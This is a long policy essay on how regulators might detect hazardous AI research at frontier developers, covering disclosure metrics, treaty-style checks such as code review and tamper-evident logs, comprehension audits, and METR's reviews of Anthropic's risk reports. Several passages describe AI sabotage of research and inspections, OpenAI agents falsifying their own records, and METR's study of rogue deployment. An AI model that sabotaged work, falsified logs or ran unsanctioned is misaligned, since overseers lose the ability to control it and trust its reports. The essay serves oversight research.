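Five of the measures come from experiments: AI systems' scores on research tasks, comparisons of AI with people and with human-AI teams, tests of whether monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research, tests for misbehaviour, and the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result. The results are not very sensitive, and companies already publish many of them, though they may leave out poor ones. A company could report the overall rate at which its monitors catch sabotage without describing the attacks that succeeded.

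Two measures rely on staff surveys. In one, researchers report how much faster AI makes them. In the other, staff report how AI contributed to major decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run. Answers to the second survey could expose a company's strategy. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for this kind of information.

Three measures of daily work track how researchers spend their time, how often AI-produced work has defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. Companies may worry that reporting defects and subversion attempts would expose weaknesses and damage confidence in their products. Time-tracking software also raises privacy concerns among employees. Detailed figures on time use could reveal a company's priorities, though broad categories of activity would reveal less.

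The remaining four describe the organisation: the number of researchers and their performance, how compute is divided between activities, the share of research spending that goes on compute, and the actions AI systems may take without human approval. Salaries and research goals are sensitive, but outsiders can already estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might work with industry-wide totals for the most sensitive figures. This would answer the racing objection, since competitors could not see who was ahead. But an oversight body could not tell from the totals which company to inspect, so it would still need each company's figures in confidence.

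The measures are more informative together. Suppose that AI systems at a company produce 10,000 changes to its code a month and people spend 5,000 hours reviewing them, an average of 30 minutes per change. If the number of changes doubles and the reviewing time stays the same, the average falls to 15 minutes. Better automatic checks might explain the drop, but if defects rose in the same quarter, a regulator would have reason to ask whether anybody still understood the work. None of the measures would reveal a biological or chemical project.

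### What a regulator could find in the reports

The laws are probably most useful with honest companies. To write a summary every three months, someone has to ask each team what its models are doing, and the answers may surprise the management. South Korea's government had a similar surprise when it prepared its nuclear declaration. A series of reports can also reveal gradual change that nobody noticed from week to week.

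A regulator can also look for contradictions. A large developer will soon be reporting to three states and the EU, publishing safety documents and talking to investors. If it told California that its internal models did little independent research but told investors that they ran most of its experiments, an official could ask which was true. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois requires machine-readable summaries. That format should make comparison easier. Because the laws use different definitions and deadlines, most mismatches will probably be innocent, as they seem to be in the chemical trade.

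Illinois will be the first of the three states to require independent compliance audits. From 2028, an auditor must judge each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. An auditor should catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The auditor would not necessarily examine the models themselves.

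California has no such requirement. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, describe the approach behind the state's law: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. They consider the law a critical first step, but conclude that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first. So far the state has relied more on companies' disclosures than on its own checks. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

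Reports work least well when a company deliberately omits something. California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks create a record that others can use against them. That seems too optimistic for a project that never leaves the company, since the record is useful only after someone learns the truth from another source.

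The fines add little pressure. At the 22 percent chance of detection in the earlier inspection example, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $220,000, which would not persuade a company to give up a project worth $100 million. The EU's maximum fine might, because for a company with a turnover of $20 billion it would be $600 million, with an expected cost of $132 million. Lawsuits and lost customers could raise the cost of getting caught in either place, but the chance of detection would probably be well below 22 percent if officials only read what the company sends them. A team that keeps a project out of the risk assessment also keeps it out of the summary, so a regulator reading the summary would have no reason to ask about it.

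## Checks on research plans, code and papers

A regulator looking for a project that a company left out of its reports has to examine the research itself. Researchers write plans, code, experiment logs and papers as part of their ordinary work, and an outsider could check any of them. Hardly anyone has tried this inside a frontier developer, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

### A catalogue written for a treaty

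Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the fullest list of such checks in June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The list covers only how countries could verify a treaty that restricts AI research, and it builds on the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. It would also restrict research on better training methods, because these would let smaller runs produce equally capable models. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

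Scher sorts 28 mechanisms into four groups and ranks them within each group. For the ranking, Scher weighs drawbacks, such as lost privacy and unfinished technology, against how well a mechanism would work on three kinds of violator: secret state projects, known companies that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with little money. Scher calls the ranking informal, and it isn't based on trials.

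| Group | Number | Examples | Usefulness without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | High, if the law makes it an offence to hide hazardous work |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, registered plans, signed statements | High, if the law requires companies to report or test such work |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of large training runs, monitoring of what AI models are asked to do | Mixed, since new methods would be legal and common |
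| Limiting spread | 3 | Keeping research-capable AI models and secret methods out of other hands | Mostly low, though companies already have reasons to guard their models |

Inspectors would look for forbidden research if there were a ban, and otherwise for hazardous research that a company had not reported or tested. The draft treaty has a category close to the latter, "controlled" research, which the authorities monitor but do not ban. Five of the checks on declared organisations would suit controlled research, and they would work best on companies that mostly obey the law.

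Suppose a team at a frontier developer wants to make a coding model better at finding software flaws, for a security product that customers will run on their own code. The draft treaty might exempt the project as a specific application, because the treaty is concerned mainly with superintelligence, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know about it.

### Registering plans

Scher proposes that companies send their research plans to the authorities before starting work. A reviewer, probably an automated one, would pick out the plans that might break the rules. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also leave a guilty company with fewer excuses. If forbidden work went ahead, either the reviewer had misjudged the plan or somebody had avoided submitting it, which would itself be a serious violation.

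*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version of these checks that does not require a ban. Companies would at first only notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would have to wait for approval, as rocket operators do before a launch. But a company's security team might only adjust an existing model, which would not count as a frontier training run.

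Ethics boards are the usual precedent for checking research plans. In the United States they review studies on people before they begin, and can demand changes or refuse approval. But their job is to protect the people taking part. Under US rules, a board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, yet those effects are the main concern with dual-use research. In 2022, SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on research with human subjects, was still considering how far boards should weigh harm to outsiders (*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*). The boards also receive few inspections. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, counts about 2,300 boards and notes that one agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year.

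Researchers use clinical-trial registers to state in advance what they will test, so that they cannot later pass off a lucky finding as the one they were looking for. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends preregistration for AI research, where publishing venues do not require it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that funding agencies require it for experiments that use AI agents as participants, but frontier developers pay for their own research and could ignore such a requirement. Preregistration would give an oversight body a dated plan to compare with later work. If the security team's plan mentioned only finding flaws but its logs showed tests of attacks, an inspector could ask about the difference.

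China already requires plan review inside AI companies. Ten agencies issued the rules in April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. A company doing AI research that may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee or hire an outside centre. The project leader submits the goals, funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods and expected uses, along with a risk assessment. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the plan, require changes or reject it, and it must usually review the project again within a year.

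Experts chosen by the government carry out a second review of projects that fall on a short list, and companies must enter those projects in a national register. The list covers systems that merge people and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour or health, systems that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making where safety is at stake. It omits cyberattack, biology and automated AI research. The security team would probably answer only to its own company's committee, and two members might be enough to approve a "minor" change to a product if the committee had approved an earlier version. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* adds that the rules set no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws.

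A competent reviewer in any country would ask the security team whether the model will also learn to exploit the flaws it finds. The team could honestly answer that it probably will to some extent, but that nobody knows how far. OpenAI needed tests to learn how far Astra's cyber abilities had advanced, so a reviewer is unlikely to be able to judge this from a plan. The sensible decision would be to let the work proceed if the team agrees to test for attack skills at set points and report the results.

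### Code review that reports only findings

Scher ranks AI-assisted code review first among the checks for declared organisations. An AI system would screen all of a company's production and research code, perhaps with its experiment logs and documents. Inspectors would see only the findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm in a particular program. The nearest precedent is the automated tools that programmers already use to look for bugs and security weaknesses, though companies use those for their own purposes, not for an inspector's.

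Researchers have begun to design ways for outsiders to check a company's code without seeing it. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor runs inside secure hardware, a sealed area of a computer that is meant to keep its contents private. The auditor reads the company's code, answers an outsider's true-or-false questions and signs the answers. *Attestable Audit* (2026) ties each verdict to a fingerprint of the code, a short string that is computed from the code and changes if anyone alters it. The inspector can then tell exactly which version the verdict covers.

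The verdict's reliability depends on the test. *Attestable Audit* gives the example of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many unusual inputs to try to make it fail. A clean result means only that nothing failed during that trial. The company might also run different code from what it submitted. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) proposes having the hardware confirm that the running program has the audited fingerprint, but that still doesn't reveal a program the company never submitted. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) lists proof that the inputs are genuine as an open problem, and notes that existing automated inspectors miss things because they read only documents or logs. Scher also worries that somebody could trick the reviewing AI, or that the AI might try to sabotage the inspection.

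The security team's code would look ordinary, because the team could use a standard training program. Its training data would attract more attention. The team has a good commercial reason to include working attacks in the data, because a product that can prove a flaw is real gives customers fewer false alarms. Asking whether the data contains working attacks would not distinguish this project from one to build a weapon, because the true answer would be yes for both.

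### Records that are hard to change

Scher also suggests requiring companies to keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing work, and to hand over selected items on request. Companies would probably accept this more readily than they would accept resident auditors, but it provides weaker evidence. Chemical weapons inspectors already have a right to see a facility's records.

A company under suspicion could rewrite its records before handing them over. Cryptography offers a standard defence, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies to AI agents. Each new entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

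hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the function that computes fingerprints. If someone deletes or edits an old record, every later fingerprint changes. The company could recompute the whole chain to hide this, so an outsider has to hold a recent fingerprint for comparison. A regulator could collect one every week without learning anything about the research. A company that deletes old files under its normal policy would have to keep enough fingerprints for the check to still work.

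*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers keep tamper-evident logs of the tools an AI agent uses, its results and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. Such logs can reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was false when it was written. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records during the Hugging Face incident.

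Sealed records are useful because inspectors can return to them once they know what to look for. If the security product went on sale and turned out to be able to break into well-defended systems, the records might show that a test in the sixth week gave some sign of this, who saw the result and what they did about it. An inspector reading the same entry in the sixth week would have had to judge, as the team did, whether one good score meant anything.

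### Papers before publication

Under Scher's version of pre-publication review, high-risk organisations would submit their results to the authorities, who might use automated classifiers to speed up the review. The NSA's experience with cryptographers suggests that a voluntary scheme would get partial cooperation. Computer scientists also often share code publicly while they work, so reviewing only the finished paper could be too late.

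Some evidence suggests that authors do not handle the risk of misuse well on their own. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks for research. Their authors recognised that others could misuse the work in 57 percent of the papers, but reported a specific countermeasure in only 15 percent, or 33 percent if general advice to defenders is counted. The papers came without code in 43 percent of cases, and some authors may have withheld it as a precaution without saying so. Even so, an official reviewer would often be the first person to ask what the authors had done about misuse.

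*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that full openness may no longer be wise for some risks, such as biological ones, and suggests graded access that the provider can withdraw. A reviewer could apply this to the security team's paper by letting the team publish the scores but share the data only with known defenders. But the company would still have the model, and if the team decided to publish nothing, the reviewer would never hear of the work.

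### Statements signed by employees

The check in this group that requires the fewest resources is a regular statement, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way or planned. If there is no ban, they could instead state that they know of no hazardous capability the company has failed to report.

The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals. Chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify their companies' financial reports, and they face criminal penalties for false statements. Personal liability gives signatories a reason to ask awkward questions before signing. If several signatures are required, a company hiding something must find several people willing to lie, any of whom might later talk.

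Scher concedes that signed statements would not work against a highly competent adversary. A company could choose signatories who know nothing, and honest people in other divisions might not know what the security team had built. Sarbanes-Oxley relies on detailed accounting standards, so a court can decide whether a figure was false, but AI has no comparable standard for "hazardous". Members of the security team could sign in good faith if they thought of their model as a defensive tool, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they knew otherwise.

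### Whether anyone understands the work

Registered plans and signed statements depend on somebody at the company knowing what the research involves. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers, and the people responsible may not have read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. The paper proposes testing researchers' understanding directly.

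Independent auditors with long-term access would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the team. They would then call the people responsible, at short notice, to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team could use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to answer questions. Together, the team members would have to explain thoroughly how the system is designed, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions. They would need to understand the results well, but would not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can.

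The proposal gives a fictional example of how a gap in a team's understanding might surface. A team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically passes on the best model. The team leader explains the design well, but when asked what happens if an experiment stops early, says that the system leaves it out of the ranking. The code instead fills in the missing scores with the median from the other experiments, so the system could pass on an unfinished model as the best, and nobody present knows whether it has.

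That team fails, and the company must pause any release, including internal use, that depends on the team's work until the team fixes the problem and shows that it understands the system. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues oppose punishing individuals, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

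Like the random inspections described earlier, these audits find a widespread problem more easily than a single lapse. If 25 percent of all projects would fail, nine random audits give a better than 90 percent chance of finding a failure. A 90 percent chance takes 22 audits if 10 percent of projects would fail, and 45 if 5 percent would. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial, which no company has yet run, with at least 22 audits and two full-time auditors. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to set up access.

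Bodkin and colleagues measured code review in 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that do AI work, to find out whether human attention is slipping. They compared early 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but their comments per thousand lines reviewed fell to 46 percent of the 2024 rate on those changes and 36 percent on changes with traceable AI use. Among changes from accounts that submitted in bulk, the share that a person reviewed fell from about half to below 30 percent.

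These figures suggest that reviewers are stretched, but they don't measure understanding. The count includes automatically generated files, and if a typical change doubles in length but draws as many comments as before, the number of comments per line halves even if reviewers are just as careful. Automated reviewers may also be catching the small mistakes that people used to comment on. Open-source projects may also differ a lot from projects inside a frontier developer, which is a good reason to run the trial.

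The security team could easily pass a comprehension audit. Its members might explain their data, code and test results perfectly without knowing why the model had become so good at attacks, and the standard doesn't require them to know. A pass would be a reason to place some trust in the team's plans and signed statements as evidence of what it did. Someone would still have to test whether the model is dangerous, which depends on what it can do to real targets and who can use it.

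### Objections and replies

Scher agrees with the critics that nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to. Clearer rules may not help much. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger. Scher and colleagues nevertheless argue that governments should set cautious limits early, because developers can't tell when a dangerous ability will appear. That is a reasonable argument for testing often but a weaker one for stopping particular projects, because cautious limits would catch a great deal of harmless work. Stopping the security team would also leave its customers' security flaws unrepaired for attackers to find.

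Researchers would lose freedom and privacy, especially under a ban. Other entries in the catalogue include monitoring software on work computers, secured offices without personal phones, and lie detectors. Scher informally estimates that making the research illegal would cut effort on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if training methods keep improving, dangerous models will eventually run on home computers, and governments would then have to choose between monitoring everyone and monitoring nobody. They also point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid some especially dangerous genetic experiments. But those biologists set their own limits, and most did not work for companies racing to sell the results.

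A register of every company's plans would be an obvious target for spies, and a reviewer could take what they had learned to a competitor. Scher proposes automating the reviews and involving people only when the software flags something. This would help, but the leakage that Daley describes would remain. The answers to twenty true-or-false questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a company would want a limit on the number of questions and a say in their wording.

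Officials could also use these powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues list political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks. China's rules show how easily safety and political aims can mix. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of an earlier draft of those rules, describes the reviews as protecting both human lives and the social order led by the Communist Party. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because whoever controls the first superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, might gain irreversible power. They propose narrow powers, shared international control and openness about how officials use those powers. Their comparison persuades only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. A regulator who only wants hazardous projects reported and tested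 can make a more modest case, because this requires much less power over researchers than a ban.

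## Outside reviewers working inside the companies

A few outsiders have already read private research records at frontier developers, with the companies' permission. METR has done most of this work, mainly at Anthropic. Anthropic periodically writes long risk reports in which it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reads a fuller version than the public gets, asks for more evidence, and publishes its opinion of both the argument and the conclusion.

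### Checking the company's own argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of these reviews. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It had considered nine ways they might do so, such as by poisoning the training data of their successors. METR interviewed key employees and received the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and samples of test data.

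METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" covering assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. It followed up with specific questions, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report. Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain private. The method could still be useful to a regulator, because a company that has answered a precise question can't later excuse an omission by saying that nobody asked.

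The review led Anthropic to change its report. METR raised six significant and 17 minor issues with earlier drafts, and three significant and nine minor ones with the published version. It found the redactions small and reasonable. It thought Opus 4 might be doing some simple misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR could agree fairly easily because Opus 4 often made clear mistakes on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, so it did not have to decide whether a highly capable saboteur could have hidden its intentions.

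In March 2026 METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Opus 4.6. It published both reviews and an account of how they differed. METR staff have also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found weaknesses in both.

By October, the argument that the risk was low relied more on the models' limited ability. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had given them. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples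 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### A survey of 16 people

The reviews of automated AI research are more relevant to detection, because they concern a hazardous capability that a company might build while improving its products. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

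METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A simple calculation shows how little 16 answers can establish. Suppose Anthropic had chosen the staff at random and all 16 had answered no. If p is the share of the whole staff who would have answered yes, the chance of getting 16 noes is:

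(1 − p)^16

This stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 17 percent, so even a unanimous survey would be consistent with one in six staff disagreeing. Those who disagreed might be the ones who used the model most.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because further evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. That absence is useful evidence only when many people outside the company can use the model, so a reviewer of an internal model would have to rely much more on the company's data.

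METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. AI that greatly accelerated research would also be dangerous, even if people still did part of the work.

### Just below the threshold

Acceleration became the main issue in the next risk report, in August. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time the company reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

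In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

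METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public wording left out an important doubt, although the company had not hidden a project or stated a false number. An estimate just below two is "not yet" two, but a regulator who read only the public version would have recorded that the company was below its threshold. METR could correct the impression because it had both versions. This is probably the best example so far of private access changing what the public knows about a hazardous capability. However, the doubt was already in the company's own document, so the case provides little evidence about whether METR could find something that nobody had written down.

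The correction was also slow. The review came sixteen weeks after 15 July, and by the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed the line, Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models, going by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR based the November review on a larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published the same day. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

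The investigators received test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, records of computing use and headcount, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. They found that the models' scores on Anthropic's combined capability index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

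METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration and, using the computing records, confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was uncertain and that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very loose evidence, because a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run.

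A shorter visit might have produced a different answer. METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, explains that its view of what could slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, even though two of the company's best-informed researchers met the team frequently. Anthropic declined a few requests for information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to trust the company's test scores.

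METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

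That is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't apply to a regulator who can keep them confidential. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. A second qualified reader would help, because METR's team was divided. OpenAI's research on its own models, published later in November, found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The two companies' results may differ because the companies do or because they used different measures. An outsider with equal access to both companies could try to find out which.

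### Four companies at once

METR had tried a broader kind of review earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. The companies also answered questionnaires about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose, METR wrote a public report.

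METR studied "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means and motive to start one, and whether the safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this limit to become considerably harder to guarantee in the following months.

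In this study, METR examined the conduct of AI agents and was not looking for research that employees were hiding. A company could easily have left a secret project out of its answers. METR also relied on each company to identify its most capable model.

Even so, the pilot showed that four competitors would let the same outsider test unreleased models and read their reasoning within one month. METR assessed whole companies instead of individual products, on a schedule unconnected to any release, which largely avoids the problem of looking too late. The companies also had no right to approve the final report. METR describes this as an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

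METR is unusually frank about what it gave up in return. A company could withdraw silently any time before it approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says its need for good relations with the companies influenced these choices.

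For an oversight body, the greatest loss may be the lack of comparisons between companies. If an inspector knew that three companies could account for how their internal models were used and a fourth could not, the inspector would want to visit the fourth first.

### Desks at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers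 could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on those terms. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. The highest level, which METR has, adds access close to an employee's.

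These terms are clearly better than those of the earlier reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions. It could also redact any private information in the November assessment. McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the new arrangement, so it doesn't show how the new terms will work.

METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The first two exclusions are ordinary, but the third could matter a great deal. Architecture is a model's basic design, and the Transformer was a new architecture whose advantage grew greatly with scale. If a similar invention made Anthropic's next model far more capable, METR might see the higher scores but not be allowed to see what caused them.

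Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Nuclear power is another useful comparison because US rules entitle a plant's resident inspectors to the same access as regular employees and forbid staff to announce an inspector's arrival.

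| | METR at Anthropic | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | Examiners at large US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | The nuclear regulator | Bank regulators |
| Access | Close to an employee's, with some subjects off limits | Equal to a regular employee's | Broad legal right to books and records |
| Publication | METR publishes, subject to narrow redactions | The regulator publishes most inspection reports | Most findings stay confidential |
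| After a bad finding | Publicity | The regulator can fine the plant or shut it down | The regulator can fine the bank or restrict its business |

METR compares well with bank examiners on publication but badly on everything that depends on legal power. METR's access depends on company policy, as Mother Jones points out, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

Inspectors with legal power can still miss a problem or fail to get it fixed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator had inspectors stationed at the plant while the damage developed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

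### Who pays, and who depends on whom

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, and check whether they behave as intended. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture could therefore lose money if Faculty's findings made customers nervous about Claude.

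Such a tie gives the public less reason to rely on a reassuring result from Faculty, though it does not make the tests wrong, and a specialist contractor may be good at finding faults that its client wants to fix. The state of Illinois may have to decide whether a sales partnership counts under its ban on financial ties between auditors and developers. According to CNA, experts have a more general concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

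To avoid financial ties, METR takes no payment from AI companies, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the November assessment, mostly for data analysis. In August METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably doesn't need the companies' money.

Personal ties are harder to avoid in a small field. One co-author of the November assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules and would now require someone in that situation to step aside. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. For comparison, US law requires senior bank examiners to wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they supervised.

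METR told Mother Jones that it considers minimising such pressures extremely important, and that it therefore refuses the companies' money and tries to disclose the terms of its investigations. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it does less to address METR's dependence on access, which a company can end more easily than it can end a $71 million budget. Someone other than management could also commission reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the risk report, but it had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

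Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all committed to outside review when they signed the White House accord in September 2026. This could reduce one commercial objection, since admitting reviewers puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors admit them too. But the accord is voluntary, so it gives auditors no legal right to enter a company or see a particular record. Mother Jones wrote in late November that requirements for independent audits were still slowly taking shape.

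### What six people can read

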